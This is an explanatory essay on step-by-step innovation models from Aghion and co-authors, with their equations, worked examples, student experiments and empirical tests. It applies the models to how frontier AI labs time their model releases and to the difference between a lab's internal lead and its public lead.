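# Step-by-step innovation models and the release timing of frontier AI labs

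## What the model is about and how frontier AI labs fit it

Step-by-step innovation models are economic models in which rival firms improve their technology one step at a time, and a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead. The economist Philippe Aghion and co-authors developed them from 1997 onwards to study how competition affects research. In these models, firms that are level with each other have the strongest reason to innovate, because a single advance puts one of them ahead of a rival whose competition keeps its profits low. A firm far ahead or far behind has less to gain from its next advance.

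Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, seem to fit step-by-step innovation models well. There are only a few of them, and each keeps improving the same kind of product while its distance from its rivals grows and shrinks. A lab with a long lead could plausibly release new systems either later or sooner than a lab with a close rival. It might wait because its customers have no better alternative, or it might release sooner because it already has the strongest systems and could start selling them at any time.

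### Schumpeter, Arrow and incremental profit

This question is part of an older dispute about whether competition helps or harms innovation. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter described a successful innovator's profits as prizes, and thought it "hardly conceivable" that firms would introduce new methods or goods if they faced perfect and immediate competition. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) restate his reasoning in modern terms in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. Research costs money before it earns any. If every rival can copy an invention immediately, the price falls to the cost of production and nothing is left to pay for the research. Governments grant patents largely for this reason.

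The American economist Kenneth Arrow came to a different view in 1962. He asked whether a monopolist or a firm in a competitive market would gain more from inventing a cheaper way to make the same product. Either could earn the same profit afterwards if it kept control of the invention. But the monopolist would gain less, because part of that profit would replace what it already earned. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

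Both arguments depend on the incremental profit a firm gains from an innovation, which is its profit after the innovation minus its profit before it. Some invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, show how this difference can support either argument.

| Firm | Profit without the innovation | Profit with it | Incremental profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monopolist | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Competitive firm, nobody can copy the invention | 0 | 100 | 100 |
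| Competitive firm, rivals copy within weeks | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If nobody can copy the invention, the competitive firm gains more than the monopolist, as Arrow argued (100 compared with 40). If rivals copy it within weeks, the competitive firm gains only 10. The monopolist has no rivals, so it still gains 40 and becomes the likelier inventor, which justifies Schumpeter's worry. Competition before the innovation raises the incentive to innovate by lowering the profit the firm would earn anyway, while competition afterward reduces the incentive by lowering the reward.

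Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that the two positions are compatible. In his account, innovation thrives when a firm can win profitable sales from its rivals by offering something better and can keep a good share of the benefit it creates. A market can have both features or neither, for instance if customers rarely switch supplier and imitation is easy.

Arrow's monopolist was secure, unlike a leading AI lab. Griffith and Van Reenen recount a 1982 reply by the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. Suppose that an outsider will get the invention if the monopolist does not, and that the two would then share the market, with the monopolist earning 20 and the newcomer 50. The monopolist should now compare the 100 it would earn by inventing with 20, since its present 60 will disappear in any case. It gains 80 by inventing and the newcomer gains 50, so the monopolist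 has the stronger incentive. This result depends on the invention being modest. If the invention were good enough for the newcomer to take the whole market, the newcomer would earn 100 and the monopolist nothing, so each would have 100 at stake.

Arrow was also writing about cheaper production, whereas a new AI model is usually a better product that a lab sells alongside its old one or in place of it. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a firm that would own both the old and new products with a firm that would sell the new product against a rival's old one. When customers differ in taste, the firm with both products gains more from adding the new one if and only if the new product is better than the old. A likely reason is that a single owner can set both prices so that the old product does not undercut the new one. The replacement effect alone therefore does not seem enough to determine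 whether a leading lab has less reason than its rivals to improve its models.

### How the step-by-step models came about

Aghion and the Canadian economist Peter Howitt published a model of economic growth in 1992 in which new products replace old ones, a process Schumpeter had called creative destruction. In the model's basic form, only outsiders innovate. The scientific background to the Nobel Prize (2025) traces this to Arrow's replacement effect. Suppose each innovation multiplies a product's quality by a factor γ (gamma) greater than 1, and the value of the firm selling it rises in proportion. If γ is 1.2, an outsider who innovates gains a firm worth 1.2 times the current incumbent, while the incumbent would gain only 0.2 times its current value from the same innovation. Outsiders keep entering until research costs as much as they gain from it, and at that cost the incumbent would lose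 money by trying to innovate.

This was a poor description of most industries. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, point out that most innovation takes place inside existing firms that already earn profits and have rivals. Their paper, which appeared in print in 2001, builds on Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1987 work on races between firms. Aghion, Harris and Vickers had turned that work into a first model of growth in 1997, in which each industry had two firms and the leader could never be more than one step ahead. The 2001 paper removed that limit. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, restored it to get exact formulas, and used the result to explain why innovation in British industries rose with competition up to a peak and then fell. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025)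 awarded Aghion and Howitt a shared half of that year's economics prize for their theory of growth through creative destruction. In his prize lecture that December, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, Aghion (2025) presented step-by-step innovation as one of two main extensions of the 1992 model.

An example with two firms shows what the extension adds. The firm that is ahead earns 100 and the firm that is behind earns nothing. When the firms are level, they avoid undercutting each other and earn 40 each. A level firm therefore gains 60 by moving ahead, and a firm that is behind gains 40 by drawing level. If a price war cuts the earnings of level firms to 10 each, the gain from moving ahead rises to 90 and the gain from drawing level falls to 10. Tougher competition thus gives level firms more reason to move ahead, which economists call the escape-competition effect, and gives firms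 that are behind less reason to catch up, which they call the Schumpeterian effect.

### What a frontier lab builds and sells

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier labs. Each trains large AI models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. The lab adjusts these settings by having the program process vast quantities of text, images and computer code. A large training run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers then train the model further to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse dangerous requests. The lab sells subscriptions to a chatbot or to software that acts on a customer's behalf. It also sells other companies access to its models, and they typically pay according to how much text the model reads and writes. Some developers publish their models' settings for anyone to download.

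A lab does not have to release a model it has finished. It may want more time to test the model for dangerous abilities, or may lack the chips to run it for millions of customers. It may prefer to use the model for its own research, or to train a smaller and cheaper model from it. Rivals can also question a public model and train their own systems on the answers. And the lab's existing model may still be selling well. OpenAI says it finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent months testing and improving it. It released the model to the public in March 2023.

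Frontier AI labs only partly match the firms in the economic models. The basic models have exactly two firms in an industry, while several labs compete at the frontier. These models also rule out leapfrogging, in which a firm passes its rival without first drawing level. The Nobel Prize background justifies this assumption by appealing to tacit knowledge, which a firm acquires only by doing the work itself. That seems partly true of AI, since labs learn a great deal from their own training runs but also hire each other's staff and read each other's papers.

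### Steps, gaps and cadence

A step is one unit of technical advance, which multiplies a firm's productivity or the quality of its product by γ. If γ is 1.2, three steps make a product about 1.7 times as good. The firm ahead is the leader and the firm behind is the laggard. The gap, which economists write as m, is the number of steps between them. When the gap is zero, the firms are at parity, or neck-and-neck. In the model that Aghion and colleagues published in 2005, the gap is the only aspect of technology that affects profits, so two firms that have climbed 12 and 11 steps earn exactly what they earned at 7 and 6.

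AI progress does not come in marked steps, so it is more practical to measure the gap between two labs in months, as the time the laggard needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. One can compare the products the labs have released, which gives the public gap, or the best systems they have built, which gives the internal gap.

One lab can lead internally while another leads in public. If Lab A finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while Lab B finishes an equally capable model in May and releases it in June, Lab A is four months ahead internally but one month behind in public. In June, Lab B's customers would reasonably take it for the leader. From January to July, Lab A holds an unreleased stock, meaning an advance it has finished but not yet put on sale.

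Release cadence is the time between a lab's successive public releases of its strongest model, not counting cheaper or smaller versions. Dating a release sometimes takes judgement, because a lab may give a model to selected customers well before everyone else can use it.

### Innovating and releasing

The original models do not include a stock of unreleased innovations. In the 2005 paper, a firm's output per worker is γ raised to the number of steps the firm has taken. As soon as its research produces another step, the gap between the two firms changes, and so do both firms' profits. In the 2001 paper, each step also immediately reduces the labour a firm needs to make its product. Firms choose how much research to do, but not when to use the results.

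This is a harmless simplification for a manufacturer. A factory that has found a cheaper method loses money every day it keeps using the old one, and it can usually adopt the new method without showing it to anybody. An AI lab has to choose when to release a model, which is a different decision from how much to spend on research. When a lab sets its research budget, it weighs the incremental profit from an advance against the cost of finding it. By the time it considers release, it has already spent that money, so it compares selling the model today with selling it later. Arrow's subtraction still applies, since a lab with the best-selling public model would partly replace its own sales.

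The step-by-step models are a better guide to release cadence when the delay between finishing an AI system and releasing it is steady. If a lab finishes a step every three months and always holds it for six, customers get each system six months late but still get a new one every three months. A constant delay shifts the release dates but not the time between them, so a theory of research would still serve quite well as a theory of releases.

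When the delay itself depends on the gap, the time between releases can grow even though the lab's research has not slowed. If the lab has been holding models for two months and extends the delay to six because its nearest rival has fallen back, one interval between releases grows from three months to seven. If it decides to release only every second step, the interval settles at six months.

Release dates alone cannot show whether a leader that releases nothing for half a year has cut back its research or has continued at full speed and kept the results in house. Step-by-step models roughly predict the first for a firm far ahead, in which case its rivals should be closing the internal gap during that time. But if the leader has kept up its research, the internal gap can widen while the public gap narrows, and an observer who sees only the products would conclude that the leader was losing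 its lead.

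## How hard a firm works at parity, one step behind and one step ahead

Step-by-step models are theories of research effort, so any prediction about releases has to start from how hard a firm works in each position. In their 2005 model, Aghion and colleagues limited the lead to one step, so the two firms are either at parity or one step apart. There are three effort levels to find: n0 for a firm at parity, n−1 for a laggard and n1 for a leader.

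### What each firm earns

Customers regard the two firms' products as identical and always spend the same total amount on them. This total is 1 in the model, so each profit figure is a fraction of the industry's sales.

A leader's technology is γ times as productive as the laggard's, which means that it makes each unit at 1/γ of the laggard's cost. It charges a price equal to the laggard's cost. The laggard cannot undercut that price without losing money, so the leader takes the whole market. Its revenue is 1 and its costs are 1/γ, which leaves a profit of

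π1 = 1 − 1/γ

If γ is 1.5, the leader produces at two-thirds of the laggard's cost and keeps a third of sales as profit. The laggard sells nothing and earns no profit.

At parity neither firm has a cost advantage. If they fight over customers until the price falls to cost, both earn nothing. If they collude perfectly, they charge what a leader would charge and take half of π1 each. The degree of competition, Δ, covers everything between these extremes:

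π0 = (1 − Δ)π1

Δ is 1/2 under perfect collusion and 1 in a price war. A firm that moves from parity into the lead raises its profit by π1 − π0, which equals Δπ1. Competition, as Δ measures it, changes profits only at parity, since the leader earns π1 and the laggard earns nothing whatever Δ is. For two AI labs with equally good models, Δ would depend on how far they cut prices to win each other's customers.

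### What research costs

A firm chooses its effort n, the rate at which its research produces the next step. The chance of success in a short interval is n times the length of the interval, and the average wait is 1/n, so an effort of 0.5 produces a step every two units of time on average. Success is random, and time already spent does not bring it closer, so waits vary widely, and about one in seven lasts more than twice the average.

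Research effort n costs a firm n²/2 per unit of time, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A laggard that puts in effort n₋₁ catches up at the rate n₋₁ + h, where h is the rate at which it copies the leader at no cost.

### The value of each position

A firm that thinks ahead considers more than this year's profits, because a lead may not last and a firm that catches up may then move ahead. The model therefore gives each position a value, which is the total profit after research costs that a firm in that position can expect from now on. V1 is the value of leading, V0 of parity and V−1 of being behind. Firms discount future profits at a rate r, which works like an interest rate.

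If the owner sold the firm for its value and put the money in a bank at interest r, the owner would receive r times the value in each unit of time. In equilibrium this has to equal what the firm itself brings in, counting both its profit and the expected change in its value. That gives one equation for each position:

rV1 = π1 + (n−1 + h)(V0 − V1)

rV−1 = (n−1 + h)(V0 − V−1) − n−1²/2

rV0 = π0 + n0(V1 − V0) + n0(V−1 − V0) − n0²/2

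The first equation describes the leader, which earns π1 now. The laggard draws level at the rate n−1 + h, and the leader's position then falls in value from V1 to V0. The second term is this expected loss.

A laggard earns no profit, so the first term in its equation is the expected gain from catching up. It reaches parity at the rate n−1 + h, and its value then rises by V0 − V−1. The last term is the cost of its research.

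The equation for a firm at parity has four terms. The firm earns π0 while the tie lasts. Its own research puts it ahead at the rate n0, for a gain of V1 − V0. Its rival's research succeeds at the same rate and leaves it behind, for a loss of V0 − V−1. The fourth term is the cost of its research. The firms are identical, so in equilibrium both choose the same effort, but each takes the other's effort as given when choosing its own.

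A firm at parity chooses n0 to make n0(V1 − V0) − n0²/2 as large as possible. One more unit of effort brings in V1 − V0 and costs n0, so the firm raises its effort until the two are equal. The laggard reasons in the same way:

n0 = V1 − V0

n−1 = V0 − V−1

Each firm's effort equals the value it gains by moving up one position. This gain is Arrow's comparison of profit before and after an innovation, extended to include everything that may happen later.

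### Why competition raises one effort and lowers the other

Subtracting the parity equation from the leader's equation, and replacing the differences in value with the efforts they equal, gives

r·n0 = π1 − π0 − (n−1 + h)n0 + n0·n−1 − n0²/2

The laggard's effort cancels out when calculating what a firm at parity gains by moving ahead. A laggard that works hard shortens the leader's lead, which makes leading less valuable. But a laggard works hard only when being behind is much worse than being level, and that makes parity less valuable by the same amount, because a firm at parity may fall behind.

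If firms are very patient, r is close to zero and the equation becomes

n0²/2 + h·n0 = Δπ1

Solving this for n0 gives

n0 = √(h² + 2Δπ1) − h

When Δ rises, the right-hand side of the first of these two equations rises, so n0 has to rise too, which is the escape-competition effect.

For the laggard, the same subtraction between the parity equation and the laggard's equation gives

n−1²/2 + (h + n0)n−1 = π0 + n0²/2

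The right-hand side contains what the laggard gets by drawing level. It gets the parity profit π0. It also gets the chance to compete for the lead, which is worth n0²/2 per unit of time after research costs. Tougher competition lowers the first and raises the second, so its effect on the laggard looks uncertain at this point. The equation for n0 settles the matter, because it implies that π0 + n0²/2 equals π1 − h·n0. Substituting this gives

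n−1²/2 + (h + n0)n−1 = π1 − h·n0

and therefore

n−1 = √(h² + n0² + 2π1) − h − n0

As competition raises n0, the right-hand side of the equation for n−1 shrinks and the multiplier h + n0 on the left grows. Both changes lower n−1. This is the Schumpeterian effect, which has two causes here. A laggard that catches up earns less profit at parity, and it also faces a rival that is working harder to end the tie.

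These formulas are exact when r is close to zero. Aghion and colleagues checked by simulation that their results also hold at positive discount rates. For the two efforts, this also follows from the algebra, because a positive r is added to h wherever h appears in the equations, and n−1 still falls whenever n0 rises.

### A worked example

Suppose γ is 1.5, so π1 is one-third, and h is 0.2, so a laggard doing no research would catch up after five units of time on average.

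| | Δ = 1/2 (full collusion) | Δ = 3/4 | Δ = 1 (price war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each firm at parity | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Effort of each firm at parity, n0 | 0.411 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Effort of the laggard, n−1 | 0.325 | 0.262 | 0.216 |
| Average wait at parity until either firm takes a step | 1.22 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Average wait until the laggard catches up | 1.91 | 2.17 | 2.40 |

The wait at parity is 1/(2n0), because two firms are trying and either may succeed first. The laggard's wait is 1/(n−1 + h). As competition goes from its lowest to its highest level, ties end about a third sooner and leads last about a quarter longer. The unit of time has no fixed length, but if it were six months, the wait at parity would fall from about seven months to less than five, and the laggard's wait would rise from about eleven months to more than fourteen.

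With full collusion, a firm at parity and a laggard would each raise their immediate profit by 0.167 by taking a step. Yet the firm at parity works harder (0.411 compared with 0.325). One reason is that a lead lasts longer than a tie, so the same increase in profit is worth more to the firm that moves into the lead.

In a price war, a laggard earns nothing even after it catches up. It still works at a rate of 0.216, because it must reach parity before it can take the lead. A laggard that cared only about immediate profit would stop. Less patient laggards cut their effort more sharply as competition rises. If r is 0.1 instead of close to zero, the laggard's effort falls from 0.287 to 0.170, a drop of 41% compared with 33% for very patient firms.

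Competition makes both firms poorer, even when they work harder. As r approaches zero, the three values grow without limit but the differences between them stay bounded, so the left-hand sides of the three value equations all approach the same number. This number is a firm's long-run average profit per unit of time after research costs, and it falls from 0.118 under full collusion to 0.067 in a price war.

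If the imitation rate h rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the firms collude fully, effort at parity falls from 0.411 to 0.264, because a lead that rivals can copy sooner is worth less. The laggard cuts its own research from 0.325 to 0.229, since more of its progress now comes from copying. It still catches up faster, at a total rate of 0.729 instead of 0.525. Easier copying therefore shortens leads and lengthens ties, which is the opposite of the effect of tougher competition.

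### Why the leader does no research

The leader's effort, n1, is zero in every column of this example and at every value of γ, h and Δ, because the gap can never exceed one step. Suppose the leader has climbed 12 steps and the laggard 11. If the leader finds a thirteenth, the laggard automatically gets the twelfth. The gap is still one step, the leader still earns π1, and its position is still worth V1. The leader would pay for research and gain nothing from it, so it does none.

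A leader chooses zero research because no amount of it can lengthen the lead, so we can't infer from that choice whether leading firms become complacent. Arrow's replacement effect or comfortable managers could make a leader less eager to innovate, but even a leader with every reason to want a longer lead would choose zero.

The assumption is plausible where a rival can easily learn an older technology once a better one exists, but less so where the laggard has to do most of the work itself. In a model where a leader can move further ahead, the leader has a reason to keep innovating. The one-step model is therefore a poor basis for predicting that an AI lab will slow down once it leads. Its useful results concern firms at parity and laggards.

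The rule also implies that the industry's best technology advances only when the firms are at parity, because the leader does no research and the laggard only reaches a level the leader has already reached. This strong prediction depends on the same assumption.

### Students in the place of firms

Researchers can seldom tell from industry data how far apart two firms' technologies are. It is also hard to isolate competition's effect on innovation, because innovation changes how much competition an industry has. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues avoided these problems in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2014; journal version 2018) by having students play a version of the model for money. They ran two experiments at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (ETH) in Zurich, with 86 and 118 participants, most of them students at ETH or the University of Zurich.

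The experiment with 86 participants tested the two effects on effort. The computer paired students, and each pair played a series of rounds. At the end of a round, a student who was one point ahead received 200 Taler, the experiment's currency, and the student behind received nothing. If they were level, each received 100 Taler in one version of the game (Δ = 1/2) and nothing in the other (Δ = 1).

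In each round, one student could invest to win a point. If one student was behind, only that student could invest, which enforced the rule that a leader cannot extend its lead. If the two were level, the computer picked one at random. The student chose a chance of success between 0% and 80%, and the cost rose with the square of that chance, so a 20% chance cost 24 Taler and a 40% chance cost 96. A student who was behind had 30 percentage points added to that chance for free, in place of the imitation rate h.

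The game had a fixed probability of ending after each round, 80% in some sessions and 10% in others. A high probability of ending gives players little reason to care about later rounds, so it has the same effect as a high discount rate.

The analysis uses only the first round of each game, when the computer assigned positions at random. Later positions depend on what the students have already done, so a student who is often behind may be someone who invests little. Before learning their first-round position, all students stated how much they would invest if they were level and if they were behind. Each student played three games in each version, which produced 516 decisions for each position.

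The table shows approximate average investments, measured in percentage points of success probability. The last two columns show the equilibrium investments for players who care only about their expected earnings, calculated by solving value equations like those above with the experiment's payoffs.

| Position and length of game | Students, Δ = 1/2 | Students, Δ = 1 | Equilibrium, Δ = 1/2 | Equilibrium, Δ = 1 |
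|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, short games | 21 | 27 | 10 | 19 |
| Level, long games | 28 | 38 | 17 | 35 |
| Behind, short games | 26 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Behind, long games | 30 | 24 | 17 | 5 |

All four changes go in the predicted direction, and none is likely to be due to chance (p < 0.01 for each). When Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues pooled short and long games, full competition raised investment at parity by 8.1 points and lowered laggards' investment by 8.2 points, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.5. This is good evidence that people respond to the model's incentives roughly as it predicts.

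The investment levels fit the model much less well. Students invested more than the equilibrium amount in every case. Laggards in short games with full competition had almost nothing to gain, but they still invested enough for a 15% chance of success on average. In long games, students responded to competition only about half as strongly as the model predicts.

The results on patience are weaker. The model implies that competition should raise investment at parity by more when firms are patient. The increase was larger in long games (10 points compared with 6), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Laggards cut their investment by about 20% in long games, compared with 42% in short ones. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues take this as support for the theory, since patient laggards look forward to competing for the lead. The difference was significant in one test (p = 0.02)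 but only marginally so in a regression. The equilibrium figures support this reading when the falls are compared as percentages, but in points the predicted fall is slightly larger in long games (12 compared with 10).

In the second experiment, 118 students each played 50 rounds against the same opponent at each of three levels of competition. All pairs started tied, the two students took turns to invest, and a leader could move more than one point ahead. For each increase of 0.25 in Δ, pairs spent about five percentage points less of their time at parity. The leading student's average final score rose from 11.7 points with the least competition to 13.5 with the most.

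In the early rounds of these longer games, students one point behind invested most under full competition, the opposite of the Schumpeterian effect. The pattern reversed towards the end. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues argue that with many rounds left, the prospect of competing for the lead outweighed the lower profit at parity. They also write that their model allows this for very patient laggards, but in the one-step equations n−1 falls as competition rises at every discount rate. Perhaps the students looked forward to leads of several points, which the one-step model excludes. The students who were behind under full competition may also have differed from those who were behind under collusion, since the computer did not assign positions after the first round.

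### How far the results extend to firms

The participants were students playing for small stakes, so they may have behaved differently from companies. In the experiment with 86 participants, the instructions by Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues set 200 Taler equal to one Swiss franc. Laggards in short games bought a 15% chance of success for 14 Taler, or seven centimes. At that price, a student might well invest out of boredom or a wish to win, which could explain much of the excess investment. A lab deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has stronger reasons to calculate, but it has to guess the payoffs and chances of success, which the students could read from a printed sheet.

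The students also could not go out of business, because they started with 5,000 Taler to cover any losses, whereas a real laggard may run out of money. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a 2017 study of Spanish firms by Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis that adds the threat of bankruptcy to the model. A laggard in danger of closing has an extra reason to innovate when competition becomes tougher, which works against the Schumpeterian effect. This extra incentive could apply to AI companies that depend more on investors' confidence than on current profits.

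A later experiment casts doubt on whether tougher competition always makes firms at parity invest more. *R&D Productivity And The Nexus Between Product Substitutability And Innovation* (Ioannou, Makris and Ornaghi, 2021) reports an experiment in which 256 University of Southampton students chose investments in a single round. Competition was tougher when customers could more easily switch between the two firms' products. Laggards again invested less as competition rose. Students at parity invested about 10 percentage points more under the toughest competition than under the weakest when research was expensive, but competition made no clear difference when research was cheap.

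This is probably because both players could succeed in the same round. If your rival is likely to succeed, your own success mainly keeps you from falling behind, and tougher competition makes staying level less profitable. In the 2005 model, two firms never succeed at the same moment, so this defensive motive is absent. That simplification seems reasonable when advances are rare, but less so in an industry where rivals often finish comparable products within a few weeks of each other.

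Two experiments also allowed students to invest while ahead, which the 86 students in Zurich could not do. In the version with expensive research, leaders invested even though the theory of Ioannou and colleagues implied that they should invest nothing.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 participants in Montreal race towards a fixed target for a prize, choosing an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round. Effort averaged about 1.7 when two competitors were level, 1.5 for the one ahead and 0.9 for the one behind. The predicted equilibrium effort was 2 at parity and, with a gap of two points or more, 1 for the leader and 0 for the follower. The results suggest that people who are ahead tend to keep working, and that effort is highest when the race is level. They do not contradict the one-step model's prediction that a leader makes no effort, because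 a finishing line gives the leader a reason to continue that the model lacks.

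## Why more competition first raises and then lowers total innovation

Tougher competition makes firms at parity innovate more and laggards innovate less, so its effect on an industry's total innovation depends on how much time the industry spends at parity. Competition also reduces that time, because tied firms pull ahead sooner and laggards take longer to catch up. Aghion and colleagues call this the composition effect. It can make total innovation first rise and then fall as competition increases, a pattern economists call the inverted U.

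### How an industry divides its time

In the one-step model, an industry alternates between ties, which end at the rate 2n0, and leads, which end at the rate n−1 + h. Let μ0 be the share of time the industry spends at parity in the long run, and μ1 the share it spends with one firm ahead. Each tie that ends starts a lead, and each lead that ends starts a tie, so over a long period the two changes must happen equally often:

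μ1(n−1 + h) = 2μ0n0

With γ = 1.5, h = 0.2 and full collusion, ties end at a rate of 0.822 and leads end at a rate of 0.525. Since μ0 and μ1 add up to 1, the industry is at parity 39% of the time. In a price war, the rates are 1.281 and 0.416, and the time at parity falls to about 25%. In an economy with many such industries, μ0 is also the share of industries at parity at any time.

Total innovation, I, is the number of steps the two firms take per unit of time. It is the average of the rates in the two states, weighted by the time spent in each:

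I = 2μ0n0 + μ1(n−1 + h) = 4n0(n−1 + h)/(2n0 + n−1 + h)

The formula is easier to understand over one cycle, meaning a tie and the lead that follows it. With full collusion, a cycle lasts 3.12 units of time on average. The firms take two steps in each cycle, one that breaks the tie and one that restores it, so they average 2/3.12 = 0.641 steps per unit of time.

Only the step that breaks the tie improves the industry's best technology, so that technology advances at half the rate I. If the unit of time were six months, the two firms together would complete a step about every nine months, but the best technology would improve only about every 19 months.

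### Where the peak lies

Effort at parity always rises with Δ, so Aghion and colleagues use n0 to stand for competition when they look for the peak. Total innovation is highest when

n0 = √((h² + 2π1)/3)

Substituting this value into the formula for the laggard's effort gives n−1 + h = n0. Leads then last twice as long as ties, because two firms are trying to end a tie and only one is trying to end a lead, so the industry spends a third of its time at parity. More competition raises total innovation as long as the industry spends more than a third of its time at parity, and lowers it once that share falls below a third. This is true for every γ and h if firms are very patient.

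The figure of one-third comes from how strongly the two efforts respond to competition. Near the peak, a change in competition that raises n0 by 1% lowers the laggard's catch-up rate by 0.5%, so ties become 1% shorter and leads become 0.5% longer. These changes cancel out if leads take up twice as much time as ties, which means ties take up one-third of the time. If ties take up more than one-third, shortening them saves more time than the longer leads add, and the whole cycle speeds up.

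With h = 0.2, firms that collude fully are at parity only 39% of the time, and more competition still raises total innovation. Aghion and colleagues explain the rising part of the curve by saying that an industry with little competition spends most of its time at parity, but the formula requires much less than that.

### Three possible curves

The inverted U is only one of three results the model can produce. The imitation rate h determines which one applies, as the example with γ = 1.5 shows.

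| Imitation rate h | I with full collusion (Δ = 1/2) | I in a price war (Δ = 1) | Time at parity, from Δ = 1/2 to Δ = 1 | Effect of more competition on I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.592 | 32.6% to 20.5% | Falls throughout |
| 0.2 | 0.641 | 0.628 | 39.0% to 24.5% | Rises to 0.647 at Δ = 0.64, then falls |
| 0.5 | 0.612 | 0.727 | 58.0% to 39.8% | Rises throughout |

When copying is slow, leads last so long that the industry spends less than a third of its time at parity even under full collusion, and more competition only reduces total innovation. When copying is fast, laggards catch up so quickly that the industry always spends more than a third of its time at parity. For γ = 1.5, the inverted U appears when the copying rate h is between about 0.112 and 0.381. For other values of γ, the limits are about 0.19√π1 and 0.66√π1.

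The curve in the middle case is very shallow because competition's large effects on the two kinds of firm almost cancel out. As competition increases, total innovation rises by 1% and then falls by 3%. If the model's unit of time is six months, the best technology would improve every 18.7 months under full collusion, every 18.5 months at the peak and every 19.1 months in a price war.

The total also includes steps that laggards get for free by copying. At h = 0.5 with full collusion, copying accounts for more than two-thirds of all catch-ups. If we count only steps that come from a firm's own research, the total at h = 0.2 falls steadily as competition increases, from 0.518 to 0.477. At h = 0.5, it follows an inverted U, rising from 0.402 to a peak of 0.431 and then falling to 0.426. The distinction matters for patent-based tests, since a firm normally can't patent something it has copied.

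To predict from the model whether tougher competition would speed up or slow down total progress at frontier AI labs, we need to know how quickly the labs can copy each other.

### The British evidence

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on data from 1973 to 1994 for 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 broad industries. They counted each company's US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. Averaging over the companies in each industry and year gave them 354 observations.

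They measured competition by subtracting the average profit margin of an industry's listed firms from 1. The margin is operating profit, minus depreciation and the cost of capital, as a share of sales. A score of 0.95 means firms keep an average of 5% of sales as profit, and a score of 1 means perfect competition. Scores ranged from 0.87 for office and computing machinery in 1973 to 0.99 for motor vehicles in 1982.

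They then fitted a curve that could bend once, adjusting for industry and year. The industry adjustment matters because some industries patent far more than others for reasons unrelated to competition. With these adjustments, the estimate relies mainly on how an industry's patenting changed as its profit margins changed. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.95, which is also the median, so about half the observations lie on each side of the peak.

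The British curve is much steeper than the model's. According to the published coefficients, expected patents are about 30% of their peak level at a score of 0.87 and about 69% at 0.99. In the one-step model with very patient firms, an inverted U never rises by more than about 10% or falls by more than about 6%, whatever the size of a step. The model predicts the British curve's shape but can explain only a small part of its rise and fall, unless competition also changes how many patents firms take out per step.

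Innovation can itself weaken competition, so a simple comparison of the two could make competition look more harmful than it is. Aghion and colleagues therefore used government reforms that changed competition for other reasons: the Thatcher-era privatisations, the European Single Market programme and decisions by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the British competition authority. Telecommunications, for example, was reformed in 1981, 1984 and 1989, and brewing in 1986. The curve hardly changed after this correction. They also found an inverted U when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but it was not statistically significant. Many firms did not report research spending before 1990, so this sample was much smaller.

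The model also predicts that tougher competition should widen the average technology gap in an industry, because firms spend less time at parity. Aghion and colleagues measured the gap by how far firms fell short of the most productive firm in their industry, and the average was 49%. The gap was slightly wider where competition was tougher. A drop of one percentage point in profit margins went with an increase of about 0.9 percentage points in the gap (standard error 0.4).

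The other prediction is that innovation should peak higher, and at a tougher level of competition, in industries where firms are usually close together. In the model, these are industries where copying is easy. Aghion and colleagues found more patenting and a steeper curve in industries with smaller gaps between firms. The two coefficients that capture this difference were jointly significant (p = 0.02), but neither was significant on its own.

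Both results fit the model. The widening gap is quite good evidence because one might expect tough competition to narrow it by driving the least productive firms out of business. But an industry-wide average of productivity is a rough proxy for the distance between two rivals, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

### Results from other countries and periods

Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, repeated the test with American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship. Hashmi used exchange rates, which change how much foreign competition an industry faces, instead of the British reforms.

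Hashmi's 2011 draft had found the opposite, that innovation rose with competition. It used a much larger sample than the British study, with 7,789 firms and 2,756 observations of 116 industries from 1976 to 2001, and different measures of foreign competition.

Hashmi's explanation for the difference between the two countries also changed. The draft assumed that American firms were closer to their rivals than British firms were, while the published article, which Griffith and Van Reenen quote, assumed the opposite. Yet the draft reported an average technology gap of 49% in both countries. If the theory can explain either result by changing an assumption that has hardly been tested against the data, neither result is strong evidence for it.

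The American industries also had an average competition score of only 0.76, compared with 0.95 in Britain. If the British curve applied to them, most would be far to the left of the peak, and more competition should clearly have raised innovation. That prediction fits the draft but not the published article. However, the scores imply margins of 24% and 5%, a difference so large that the two scores may not measure quite the same thing.

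Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition*, also challenges the curve, using the original British data. The paper found that innovation rose with competition from 1973 to 1982, but found no relationship afterwards. Correa links the change to a new American court for patent appeals, which opened in 1982. This is plausible because the British study counted American patents, so a change in American law could have altered the counts without any change in innovation. However, splitting such a small dataset also makes a curve harder to detect in either period.

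Two other studies found no sign that competition reduces innovation. Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, used patents and productivity growth to study American manufacturing over more than two decades. The Spanish study by Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis found that innovation rose with competition. Their version of the model, which includes the threat of bankruptcy, can produce either a rising curve or an inverted U.

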